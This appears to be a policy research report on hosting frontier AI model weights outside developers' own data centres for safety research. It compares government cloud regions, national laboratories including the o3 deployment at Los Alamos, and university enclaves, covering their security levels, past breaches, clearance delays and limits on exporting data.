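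The escorts often couldn't tell what the commands did. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said an escort would have no idea if a script with a harmless-sounding name did something malicious. He also said the foreign engineers could have disrupted only a limited range of systems and that the arrangement at least produced a recording and a witness. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president, said audit logs and other safeguards left minimal risk. Microsoft said its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems.

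Recordings and logs are a weaker safeguard for model weights than for most systems. They can help investigators find and reverse a malicious change, but they can't undo the theft of a file. ProPublica identified no attack that came through the escorts, but noted that it is difficult to know whether one ever happened.

Microsoft said it had described the escorts to the government in its authorization documents, but a security plan it had submitted to the Defense Department, which ProPublica later obtained, didn't mention foreign engineers or operations in China. John Sherman, the department's chief information officer under President Biden, said he hadn't known about the escorts, and a DISA spokesperson struggled to find anyone at the agency who did. This counts against the premise about verification as well as the one about staff, because DISA's reviewers can only assess the arrangements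 a vendor tells them about.

Microsoft announced in July 2025 that it would stop using China-based engineers for Defense Department systems. The department later banned all its technology vendors from using personnel based in China, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). Microsoft wouldn't tell ProPublica whether engineers in other foreign countries would take over the work. Amazon and Google declined to comment on whether they used escorts, and Oracle didn't respond.

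Software updates are harder to protect than staff access. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who promoted the escort idea, recalled asking a FedRAMP official whether only US citizens had worked on the code in another vendor's product, and the official couldn't be sure. This is a weak defense of the escorts, but the problem is real. A classified region runs a close copy of the vendor's commercial cloud, so it contains code written by the vendor's global workforce. An attacker who could alter that code before it reached the region would not need staff access.

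States have already attacked government systems through their suppliers. In 2020, Russian state hackers got into several US agencies through software made by SolarWinds. In early 2024, Microsoft disclosed that another Russian operation had gained access to some of the company's source code repositories and internal systems. An attacker who can read source code but not change it can still use it to find flaws.

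### The 2023 Exchange Online intrusion

An attacker may also be able to bypass the vendor's staff by stealing the keys its login system uses. When someone logs in to a cloud service, the login system issues a token, a piece of data that proves who the user is, and signs it with a secret key. The service accepts any token with a valid signature, so anyone who steals the key can impersonate users without their passwords.

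In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a Chinese state-affiliated group, used a stolen Microsoft key to get into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. These figures come from the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated major incidents.

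Several mistakes at Microsoft made this possible. It had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021, but postponed doing so. That year it stopped replacing its consumer keys altogether, after a manual replacement led to a major outage, and had no automatic warning for old keys. A separate flaw let Exchange Online accept the consumer key for business and government accounts. Together, the key and the flaw gave the hackers access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

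The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion. It noticed unusual access to its mail systems on June 15, and the next day a detection rule that its staff had written set off several alerts. The rule used a log available only to customers who paid for a premium license. When the Board completed its review nine months later, Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses but still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. It had published a probable explanation in September 2023 and soon realized that it had no evidence for a central part, but didn't correct the explanation until March 2024.

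No permission setting at the State Department could have stopped a forged token that Microsoft's systems accepted. A research host that relies on its vendor's login system would have the same weakness. The hackers stole email, which is usually easier to reach than a well-protected weight file, but the security company Wiz concluded that the hackers' signing key could have forged tokens for many other types of application. A developer could reduce this risk by encrypting the weights with a key it controls and requiring approval through a separate system before anyone uses that key.

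ProPublica reports that the hackers got into GCC, the lower-cost version of Microsoft's government office suite, which FedRAMP had authorized. The Board mainly blamed Microsoft's security culture, but recommended that NIST update its catalog of security controls to deal better with attacks on cloud login systems. It also wanted FedRAMP to be able to order special reviews after serious incidents.

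The Board said that other vendors had better defenses against this kind of attack. Google keeps a record of the tokens it issues wherever possible, which makes a forgery stand out, and Amazon ties each signed request to one action. The intrusion is therefore much stronger evidence about Microsoft in 2023 than about government clouds in general. Microsoft may also have improved since then. Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen the company make a significant effort to strengthen its basic security.

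### How much these cases say about classified regions

None of these three cases involved a classified region. GCC High is an unclassified office suite, and Exchange Online is an email service that users can reach over the internet. According to Fox News, DISA said the escorts worked "in select unclassified environments."

A classified region would have blocked the easiest route in each of the two security failures. Its staff must be US citizens with clearances, so a foreign engineer could not simply dictate commands to an escort. A hacker with a forged token would have to get onto a closed network to use it. A tampered update could enter the region by the same inspected route as a genuine one, but the network's separation would make it harder for the attacker to get a terabyte of weights out.

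Some of the underlying problems could carry over, because the same companies run both kinds of region with much of the same software. A vendor that loses track of an old key in its commercial cloud might do so elsewhere. Cleared staff are also obvious targets for foreign intelligence services. ProPublica notes that about a decade ago, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese state stole personal information on more than 22 million people, most of them applicants for security clearances. A spy could use such records to decide whom to bribe or blackmail.

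Outsiders have little evidence about whether classified regions would withstand a state attacker. DISA wouldn't release the authorization documents that covered the digital escorts, even though those documents concerned unclassified systems. Independent researchers regularly find flaws in commercial clouds, but they can't connect to a classified network to look for them. Journalists learned about GCC High from internal documents and former officials, but people who disclosed similar details about a Secret region could go to prison. If a state broke into a classified region, the government would have good reasons to keep the breach secret.

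The absence of reported breaches is therefore not very reassuring. Suppose someone believes there is a 20 percent chance that a state has broken into a particular region, and that the public would hear about only one in ten such break-ins. Hearing nothing should lower the estimate only to about 18 percent. If the public would hear about nine in ten, it should fall to about 2 percent.

The government's continued use of these regions is somewhat better evidence, because officials with clearances can see assessments and incident reports that outsiders can't. But agencies sometimes keep using a product because it would be hard to leave, as with GCC High. Agencies also benefit enough from the cloud to justify some risk to their data, while a developer may get very little from depositing its weights there.

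A host that falls short of SL5 can still be a reasonable choice, because the more relevant comparison is with the developer's own security. Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, estimated informally in the talk *Security* that most frontier AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3 in May 2025. If that was roughly right, a classified region with cleared staff and no internet connection was probably harder to steal weights from than most developers at the time. Developers have probably improved their security since, so the advantage may now be smaller.

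Even a very secure host adds some risk, because the developer keeps its own copy. If, for illustration, the chance of theft in a year were 10 percent at the developer and 5 percent at the host, and the two risks were independent, the chance of theft of at least one copy would be 14.5 percent. The research therefore has to be valuable enough to justify a second copy.

### Proposals for a national effort to reach SL5

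Nevo argues that AI companies won't reach SL5 on their own, because they would bear only part of the harm from a theft and a company that spent heavily on security could fall behind competitors that didn't. Nevo therefore proposes a two-to-three-year government program, led by the White House, to develop the necessary hardware, software, staff vetting and buildings.

The building program would start with a feasibility study, which would also examine whether existing government and commercial sites could be upgraded. The Defense Department or the Department of Energy would then support small pilot sites that could run models but not train them from scratch. Full-scale data centers would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them through partnerships with private organizations, much as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

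The pilot sites are the part of the proposal most relevant to research deposits. Nevo suggests using them to test security technology, run sensitive government work and, in an emergency, house a model found after training to need stronger protection. Safety researchers would need similar facilities, since they mostly study finished models. However, the proposal doesn't mention outside researchers, and it would give physical access only to the vetted people needed to operate a site.

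Thiergart agrees that SL5 requires help from the government but doubts that the government's usual methods would suit AI companies. In Thiergart's view, US clearances take too long, and a large share of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens. Strictly dividing information among employees would also slow research, and few engineers would move to a remote site. The SL5 Task Force instead wants companies to prepare so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

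Nevo also proposes quarterly attacks on important AI systems by teams from the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA. The teams would use previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and deception, and would sometimes start with an employee's login details. Commercial testers can't reproduce everything a state can do, so these exercises would give much more direct evidence than an authorization does of whether a host would withstand a state attacker. The results would probably be classified, so a developer would need cleared staff to read them.

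## National laboratories and universities as hosts

The government-owned sites that Nevo proposes would resemble the Department of Energy's national laboratories, some of which already keep nuclear weapons data on closed networks. The laboratories also have supercomputers that outside scientists can use over the internet. Many universities have supercomputers too, though usually smaller ones. These sites follow different rules and would stop different attackers, even though they are all called research computing centers.

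All but one of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). The government pays for each center's work, a contractor runs it, and an agreement with the government limits what the center may do for anyone else. Triad National Security, LLC, for example, runs Los Alamos for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. Triad's employees would look after any model weights deposited there, but a federal official decides whether a computer may operate.

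None of these hosts needs FedRAMP approval for its own machines, because FedRAMP covers commercial cloud services.

| Host | Who authorizes the system | Main rules | Who may log in | Separation from other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified laboratory machine | An NNSA official | Federal rules for national security systems and nuclear weapons data | People with a clearance and a need to know | A closed network, with permissions dividing projects |
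| Open-science laboratory machine | An Energy Department official | The NIST catalog, typically at the Moderate level | Scientists with an approved project, including some from abroad | Separate processors for each job, but a shared network and shared storage |
| Laboratory research enclave | An Energy Department official; the data's owner must also agree | Moderate controls plus the data owner's terms | Named members of an approved project | Separate login machines and storage, but often shared processors |
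| University enclave | The university, sometimes after an outside assessment | NIST's rules for sensitive government data held outside government | People approved by the university under the data owner's terms | A separate cluster or locked-down virtual machines |

### Classified machines at the weapons laboratories

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia design and maintain nuclear weapons for the NNSA. Their classified supercomputers hold Secret Restricted Data. Restricted Data is a legal category for information about nuclear weapons and the materials in them. A person normally needs a Q clearance, the Energy Department's counterpart to a Top Secret clearance, to see Restricted Data classified as Secret.

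The security rules start from the same NIST catalog that FedRAMP uses. A federal committee on national security systems tells agencies how to choose controls from it, and the Energy Department adds its own orders. Outsiders can't read the resulting assessments, so the best public evidence about a laboratory's security is the kind of data the government keeps there, as with a Top Secret cloud region.

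A clearance alone doesn't give a user access to every file on a classified network. Los Alamos has built Terrier, a chatbot that searches more than two million documents, many of them about weapons, on its classified network. In its magazine, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) described how hard it is to ensure that each user has both the clearance and the need to know for particular files. A deposit of model weights would require a similar system that lets many people query the model but very few access the weights.

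Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, published in April 2026, describes a robotic library of magnetic tapes where the laboratory stores nuclear data too sensitive to keep on an accessible network. A host could store weights this way between experiments, but it would have to load them onto a computer to run the model.

### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

The closest public case to a research deposit is also at Los Alamos. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company and Los Alamos had already worked with biology laboratories to assess whether advanced models could help someone make a biological weapon.

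Vox reports that in May 2025 OpenAI representatives, accompanied by armed security, delivered the weights of the company's o3 model by hand in locked metal briefcases. Neither side has explained why, but hand delivery avoids sending the file over a network, where someone might intercept it.

Venado has 2,560 chips that each combine an ordinary processor with an AI accelerator, plus 920 chips without accelerators. Each accelerator has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, according to the laboratory's figure for that generation of hardware. OpenAI has not published o3's size, but a one-terabyte model would fit in the memory of 11 accelerators. Even with twice that number to leave room for working data, one copy would occupy less than 1 percent of the machine. A host could therefore run a deposited model for a small research group on a small part of its supercomputer. Serving thousands of people takes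 more computing power. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand for o3 was immediately overwhelming.

The users, staff at the three weapons laboratories, type questions at their desktop computers, much as they would with the public version of ChatGPT. Los Alamos National Laboratory's launch announcement (2025) lists plutonium aging and safeguards against biological threats among the planned research areas.

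#### The dates and the model's name

The public accounts of which model Los Alamos received vary in detail but are compatible. In January 2025, OpenAI promised "o1 or another o-series model," and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) promised the latest o-series models. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April, a few weeks before the delivery, and the laboratory named o3 on August 28. The National Nuclear Security Administration's release of the same day, *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025), has almost the same text but refers only to the latest "o-series" models. Some of the announcements refer to "models" in the plural, so OpenAI may have installed more than one.

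The date of Venado's move to a classified network is harder to establish. Vox puts it in August 2025. But Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025), dated May 15, describes Venado as already moving and quotes a laboratory official saying that the move "happened quickly." On August 28, the laboratory wrote that Venado had moved "earlier this year," which suggests a date before August. A June community newsletter still says that Venado "will be moved," but this is weak evidence because the newsletter reprints the January announcement.

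Most likely, OpenAI delivered the weights in May, the laboratory began moving Venado at about the same time, and o3 was in use on the classified network by late August. The move may have finished in August, or the laboratory may simply have announced it then. According to the spring 2026 issue of the laboratory's magazine, OpenAI's models began running on Venado about a year earlier, which supports the earlier part of this sequence.

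It is also unclear whether, or for how long, o3 ran on the unclassified network. Vox says that "the system" initially served a wide range of science, but this could mean either o3 or Venado. Venado had spent its first year on unclassified work in areas such as materials, disease treatment and energy grids, and the move to the classified network cut off some of those projects. If an unclassified machine holding deposited weights were moved in the same way, safety researchers could lose access to them, and the weights might then have to stay on the classified network.

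#### OpenAI's control over the copy

OpenAI's January 2025 announcement contains the only public description of the company's continuing role. For work on nuclear security, OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances. It didn't say whether its reviewers can forbid a use or only comment on it. OpenAI made these promises before the installation, and neither party has published the contract.

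The announcement also leaves out most of the technical controls a developer would want in a deposit. OpenAI could have supplied an encrypted file and kept control of the key, or it could have given the laboratory everything needed to run and copy the model. Nobody has said publicly which it did, or whether Venado's administrators can read the weights in memory. OpenAI normally monitors its own servers for misuse, but it can't monitor a closed network unless cleared staff work there or the laboratory shares its logs. Microsoft also had a part in the deployment, which OpenAI didn't describe.

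It is also not public whether OpenAI can demand that Los Alamos destroy the copy, or what will happen to it when the laboratory retires Venado. According to Vox, the laboratory's supercomputers now last about three to five years on average. Venado dates from 2024, so it could be retired before the end of the decade.

The laboratory may or may not have permission to retrain o3. Vox describes data from more than 1,000 past nuclear tests as training data for AI, but doesn't say that anyone has trained o3 on it. The laboratory could instead use the data to train its own smaller models, or let o3 look up documents without changing its weights.

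The Los Alamos deployment is strong evidence that a leading developer will let a copy of a recent closed model leave its own and its cloud partner's data centers, and good evidence that a laboratory can get such a model working on its own hardware. It is much weaker evidence about safety research, because no public account describes anyone at Los Alamos examining o3's activations, and scientists can use a model through a chat window without access to them. OpenAI also had incentives that wouldn't apply to a deposit made for safety research, including closer ties with the government and a prominent scientific customer.

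#### The next machines

Los Alamos is preparing two larger systems for AI, Mission for weapons research and Vision for more open science. Vox reported that both should start in summer 2026, but in July Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) still described them as forthcoming, and only a first test server was arriving.

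Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (2026) gives March 2028 as the date when the laboratory's Mission machine should begin classified production work. One part, Starlight, is for running frontier AI models and was due for delivery in November 2026. It links 72 accelerators with 280 gigabytes of memory each, about 20 terabytes in total, so it could hold several very large models at once. Another part, Sandstone, is due in September 2027 and is meant for training models, including ones with more than 500 billion parameters.

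A machine like Sandstone could support experiments that retrain a deposited model, which a system built only for answering prompts might not. But Mission's stated purpose is to maintain the nuclear stockpile, so safety researchers would have to compete with that work for computing time.

### Open-science machines and Oak Ridge's CITADEL

The Energy Department also runs supercomputers, such as Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, as user facilities open to outside scientists. Research teams submit proposals, and those that reviewers approve get a fixed amount of computing time. The time is generally free for teams that publish their results, while companies that want to keep their results secret pay. Staff check users' identities and citizenship, but users don't need security clearances and many never visit the site.

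Users connect over the internet with a one-time code to a login machine, where they prepare programs and queue them as jobs. A scheduler assigns each job a set of processors, which no one else can use until the job ends. All jobs share the internal network and large storage systems. File permissions keep one project from reading another's data, but an attacker who gained administrator privileges could ignore them.

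The facilities are also very good at moving data, which is a problem for protecting model weights. Scientists need to move enormous datasets in and out, so the laboratories run special transfer machines on very fast research networks. At 100 gigabits per second, a terabyte would leave in 80 seconds. The draft SL5 Standard calls for a hardware cap that makes the same transfer take months or years.

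Oak Ridge has stricter arrangements for sensitive data. Its CITADEL framework, first built for the earlier Summit supercomputer and later extended to Frontier, lets approved teams use the laboratory's large open machines for data such as patients' health records. The laboratory has worked on veterans' health data with the Department of Veterans Affairs. CITADEL users have a separate login machine and file storage from ordinary users, and must connect from internet addresses approved by the laboratory. Their jobs still run on the main supercomputer, so the laboratory can protect sensitive work without buying a second one.

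CITADEL shows that a shared supercomputer can handle legally protected data under terms set by an outside owner. A developer could ask for similar terms for its weights, but the two kinds of data face different threats. A medical researcher in an enclave needs to read the records and is allowed to, so the enclave mainly keeps everyone else out. A developer that deposits weights also wants to prevent approved researchers from taking the file. Oak Ridge would have to add a layer between the researchers and the weights, such as a service that runs their experiments and returns only the results. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an academic service, already works roughly this way for models with public weights.

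A slow leak is also less damaging for weights than for health records, provided that someone notices it before the thief has the full set. One percent of a model's weights is nearly useless by itself, while 1 percent of a set of patient records still contains information about real people.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's largest AI program, by executive order in November 2025 to build a national AI platform for science. It aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. By December 18, 24 organizations had signed memorandums of understanding with the department, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). The program might seem to offer a route to more deposits of model weights like the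 one at Los Alamos.

These memorandums are early agreements to cooperate, and in describing them the companies mention access far more than weights. According to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), its memorandum sets up a framework for sharing information and leaves specific projects to later agreements. OpenAI mentions the Venado installation as existing work and doesn't announce another. Anthropic wrote that it "seeks to provide" researchers with its Claude models and a team of engineers, who could build agents and connect Claude to scientific instruments. Anthropic could do all of this while the weights stay in a data center that it or a cloud vendor controls.

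The companies' later contributions follow the same pattern. In July 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from members of the Genesis Mission Consortium, the program's body for outside partners. These included computing credits, cloud infrastructure, expertise and "access to foundational AI models." *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that 11 partners committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits in October, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. Customers normally spend a model developer's credits by sending requests to its service, so OpenAI's $200 million is probably another form of access.

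Laboratories have already done useful work with AI models without holding the weights. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to imitate cyberattacks on a model of a water treatment plant. The laboratory estimated that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks. It built the software around Claude and supplied the test plant, while Anthropic supplied access to the model. FedScoop reported that up to 10,000 employees at Lawrence Livermore gained access to Claude through an ordinary business product, with a FedRAMP High version to follow. Most scientists want answers from a model and have no interest in its internals, so hosting the weights at a laboratory would add cost and bring them little benefit.

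The executive order directs the department to develop standard "model-sharing agreements" and clear policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets, according to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. This could eventually matter for deposits, because a standard contract would spare each laboratory and developer from negotiating these terms from scratch. But "model-sharing" could equally refer to models that the laboratories build themselves. Slides published in March by the Department of Energy (2026) describe a Transformational AI Models Consortium, which works on models and scientific data and drafts intellectual property terms for partnerships between companies and laboratories.

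None of the announcements commits a developer to placing the weights of a closed model at another laboratory. A classified project could involve such a transfer without public notice, so the lack of an announced commitment is better evidence about the open-science laboratories than about the weapons laboratories.

### University enclaves

No federal official authorizes a university's computers, so the university's own managers usually accept the risk, within whatever terms the data's owner imposes. A hospital may require compliance with health privacy law, and a defense contract may bar foreign nationals from the project.

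NIST's *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-171) sets the usual terms for handling controlled unclassified information. The 2020 version, which the Defense Department wrote into its contracts, has 110 requirements, which NIST reorganized into 97 in 2024. They cover such things as login codes, records of user activity, encryption and training. For years, most universities and other contractors assessed themselves, but in November 2025 the Defense Department began phasing in a certification program that requires an outside assessment for many contracts. Outside defense work, the National Institutes of Health has adopted SP 800-171 for researchers who use its controlled human genetic data.

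Controlled unclassified information covers information that the government creates or owns, or that someone creates or holds for it, so a company's weights don't qualify merely because a university stores them. A developer that wanted the same protections would have to require them in its contract with the university and decide who checks that they are in place.

Supercomputers don't fit these rules well, because NIST wrote them mainly for ordinary office systems. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security* (SP 800-223, 2024) therefore divides a supercomputer into four zones. Users log in and transfer data through an access zone, run programs in a computing zone, and keep files in a storage zone, while administrators work from a management zone. A center can then apply its strictest monitoring where users and data enter, without slowing down thousands of processors with security software.

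Deposited weights would sit in the storage zone, and the model would run in the computing zone. Researchers normally run their own programs in the computing zone too, and a program that can load the weights can usually save another copy. SP 800-223 helps a center organize its defenses, but a host would still have to prevent this copying. The draft controls that NIST published in January 2025 to accompany the guidance start from the Moderate level of NIST's control catalog, so even a center that followed all of them would not match FedRAMP High.

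The University of Florida's enclave uses stronger separation than an ordinary campus cluster. It runs on tiCrypt, a system that Tera Insights developed with the university. Users work inside locked-down virtual machines, and tiCrypt encrypts files with keys that the users hold. The university's administrators can keep the system running without being able to open the stored files. This would reduce one of the insider risks of a deposit, since fewer of the host's staff could steal the weights.

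But tiCrypt gives the keys to the researchers, because it is designed for people who own the data or have permission to read it. A developer would want to hold the keys itself and limit the researchers to running experiments. The decrypted weights would also be exposed in memory while the model ran. The university could probably adapt the system, but it would then be building something new instead of relying on an enclave with a working record.

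### The attackers each host could stop

SP 800-171 and FedRAMP High both draw on NIST's catalog of security controls, but SP 800-171 starts from the Moderate baseline and FedRAMP High from the High baseline. For SP 800-171, NIST kept the Moderate controls that protect confidentiality and dropped some that only a federal agency would need. Both standards rank data by the damage a breach would cause, and neither specifies a class of attacker that a compliant system should be able to stop.

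NIST addresses state attackers more explicitly in a supplement, SP 800-172, which adds requirements against "advanced persistent threats," meaning skilled, well-funded groups that keep trying for months or years. The supplement is meant for critical programs and especially valuable data. A university that meets only SP 800-171 has therefore not adopted the measures NIST recommends against such groups. The Defense Department requires some of these measures for its highest certification level, but few university enclaves are likely to need that level for their current work.

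Nobody has publicly rated these hosts on RAND's scale, so any comparison is a rough judgment. A well-run university enclave would probably stop a capable professional working alone (SL2). It would have more trouble with a criminal group or a dishonest insider (SL3), partly because campuses have small security teams and high turnover among students and visitors. An ordinary open-science machine seems about as secure, despite its larger and more experienced staff, because so many people can run their own code on it.

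A FedRAMP High region is likely to be stronger than either. Its vendor can pay for constant monitoring and specialist teams, and with dedicated machines and strict contract terms it might reach SL3. The intrusions and failed checks at Microsoft are good reasons not to assume more. A classified laboratory machine is the most likely to stop a leading state's routine operations (SL4), because it combines cleared staff, armed guards and a closed network. But this judgment rests on the system's design and the value of what it already protects, and the SL5 Standard would require further controls against a top-priority attack.

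If SL3 is the minimum for a deposit, a university or open-science laboratory would need more than its existing enclave. It could buy a small separate cluster, disconnect it from the fast transfer machines and run only approved experiments on the model, but the campus would then mainly be contributing a building and staff.

### The laboratories' security record

States have repeatedly attacked the laboratories and the agency that oversees them. In July 2025, hackers exploited previously unknown flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint document-sharing software to break into organizations around the world. Microsoft linked the wider campaign to three groups based in China, two of them working for the state. The Energy Department confirmed that the attack had affected the NNSA but said it involved only a very small number of systems. Bloomberg reported that the hackers weren't known to have obtained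 any sensitive or classified information.

The trade publication CSO later reported that the intruders had reached the Kansas City National Security Campus, an NNSA plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts for US nuclear weapons. The plant's role makes this alarming, but SharePoint is an office system, and access to it is far from access to the classified network. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether the same attackers could have reached Venado.

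The SharePoint attack is also a small point in favor of commercial clouds. The flaws affected servers that organizations ran themselves, not the version in Microsoft's cloud, and the Energy Department credited its wide use of that cloud for limiting the damage. A laboratory that runs its own systems avoids the risk posed by a vendor's foreign support staff, but it has to find and install every urgent fix itself.

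The department had a similar experience in 2020, when the Russian operation that spread through SolarWinds software reached its networks, including the NNSA's. The department said then that the malware had affected only business networks. In both cases, the public evidence suggests that separating classified systems from office systems worked, although the public would probably not hear about a case in which it had failed.

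Network separation did not stop an insider at Los Alamos in the 1990s. Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there, moved nuclear weapons codes from the classified network to an unclassified one and copied them onto portable tapes. Lee pleaded guilty in 2000 to one count of mishandling national defense information, and prosecutors dropped the other 58 charges. The government never charged Lee with giving the codes to another country, but it also never recovered some of the tapes, which Lee said he had destroyed. The laboratories have since tightened their controls on portable media, but this is still the episode in their record most relevant to a deposit of model weights, because a cleared employee could take the files through legitimate access, without exploiting a software flaw.

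Much less capable attackers have breached academic computing centers. In May 2020, intruders broke into supercomputers in several European countries, in some cases to mine cryptocurrency. Investigators found that the intruders had used university researchers' stolen login credentials, which let them move from one center to another. ARCHER, then the United Kingdom's national academic supercomputer, shut out its users for more than a week while staff replaced passwords and keys. If a deposit gave researchers direct access to the weight file, the file's security would depend on the security of every computer they log in from.

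## Who could study the weights at each host, and how

A host must let researchers do useful work on a frontier model as well as protect it. Its usefulness depends on who is eligible, how much access they have to the model's internals, what software they can bring, how quickly they can repeat an experiment, whether they can publish, and how soon new models arrive. The most secure hosts are usually the worst on these points, although good software can partly compensate.

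### Citizenship, clearances and waiting times

Only people with a security clearance can use classified cloud regions and classified laboratory machines, and a clearance normally requires US citizenship. Researchers can't apply on their own, because an employer or agency has to sponsor them. At the intelligence agencies, the clearance process starts only after a conditional job offer, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*.

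| Applicant | Access | Typical wait | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contractor's employee | Top Secret | 243 days | Average of all cases, 2026 |
| Defense contractor's employee | Secret | 197 days | Average of all cases, 2026 |
| Energy Department contractor's employee | Q (roughly Top Secret) | 153 days in one month, 187 in another | Fastest 90 percent of cases, 2025 |
| Energy Department contractor's employee | L (roughly Secret) | 96 days | Fastest 90 percent of cases, early 2025 |
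| Intelligence agency recruit | Classified work | 9 to 12 months | Average for the whole process |
| Foreign scientist from a "sensitive" country | Unclassified laboratory | About 60 days | Berkeley Lab's planning estimate, 2026 |
| Foreign scientist from another country | Unclassified laboratory | About 21 days | Berkeley Lab's planning estimate, 2026 |

The defense figures come from ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with clearances. A 243-day wait would take up two-thirds of a researcher's one-year fellowship. More than half of that wait is for adjudication, when officials decide the case after the investigation ends. Investigations have become much faster. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) puts the investigation for high-risk positions, including Top Secret ones, at 60 days, down from a peak of 157. The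 60-day figure excludes the slowest tenth of cases.

The Energy Department's clearances look quicker partly because its figures also leave out the slowest tenth of cases. The department's figures come from ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025) and the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). All these numbers are approximate. Federal auditors at GAO found inaccurate or incomplete figures among the statistics the government used to oversee clearances in 2024.

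A defense official told the advisory committee that 98 percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably, so for US citizens the main obstacles are the wait and finding a sponsor. A university that wanted its staff to do classified work on campus would also need an accredited facility, and industry members of the committee said that accreditation takes 12 to 18 months. Congress has set up a pilot program that lets universities and small contractors do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's systems instead. A research group could use the program to avoid building its own facility, but its members would still need clearances.

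Nobody needs a clearance at an open-science laboratory such as Berkeley Lab, which bars classified information from its site. Foreign scientists still go through a review, and the Energy Department counts permanent residents as foreign. A green card holder could therefore help run a cloud region for sensitive defense data as a "US person" but would have to be processed as a foreign national to use an open laboratory's supercomputer. Berkeley Lab advises allowing 60 days for people who were born in, are citizens of, or are affiliated with a country on the department's sensitive list. The department repeats its reviews every two years, and approval at one laboratory doesn't carry over to another.

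The weapons laboratories are stricter even on unclassified machines. Lawrence Livermore's terms for subcontractors (LLNL, 2024) allow only US citizens to use its computers unless the laboratory approves each exception in writing. A Los Alamos job notice on Monster cites a federal law that bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from facilities supporting the nuclear weapons laboratories unless they hold green cards.

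Universities and FedRAMP High regions have no general citizenship rule for researchers, but export law applies everywhere. Berkeley Lab's *Foreign Visitors* explains that giving a foreign national non-public software or technical data inside the United States can count as an export to their home country and may require a license. A developer would need legal advice on whether this rule covers its weights, and whether it also applies to a researcher who can run experiments on a model without receiving the file.

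### The amount of data in one interpretability study

Suppose a research group wants to find out whether a model's activations mark a statement as false while its output presents the statement as true. The study might run as follows:

1. Run the model on many true and false statements and record the activations.
2. Look for a pattern that separates the two groups, then strengthen or remove it while the model is running and see whether the answers change.
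3. Fine-tune the model to answer more honestly and check whether the pattern is still there.
4. Publish the method and results in enough detail for others to repeat the work.

This study needs white-box access. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a model's text output is enough to show that the model can do something at least once, but never enough to establish how its internal mechanisms work. Even open weights are only sometimes enough, because some questions also require the training data or training code. A group with deposited weights could locate the pattern in the example but might not be able to tell which part of training produced it.

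The recording in step 1 would be larger than the model. Take a model with 100 layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers per token at two bytes per number. For one million tokens, or about 750,000 English words, these activations take up 1,000,000 × 100 × 16,384 × 2 bytes, which is about 3.3 terabytes. A standard model of this shape has around 320 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 640 gigabytes. The recording would be about five times as large as the weights the host has to protect, and larger than the weights of a trillion-parameter model.

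A limit on outgoing data can't protect the weights while letting the recording out quickly, because the recording is larger. Any connection fast enough to export the recording in a day could export the weights in about five hours. The recording would take 38 days to export under a cap of one megabyte per second, and more than three years under the stricter cap of 32 kilobytes per second from the SL5 example.

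Reviewing the data by hand wouldn't solve this problem, because no reviewer could tell by looking at the recording's roughly 1.6 trillion numbers whether they were activations or a disguised copy of the weights. An automated check could rerun the experiment and compare the results, but then the host might as well do the analysis itself.

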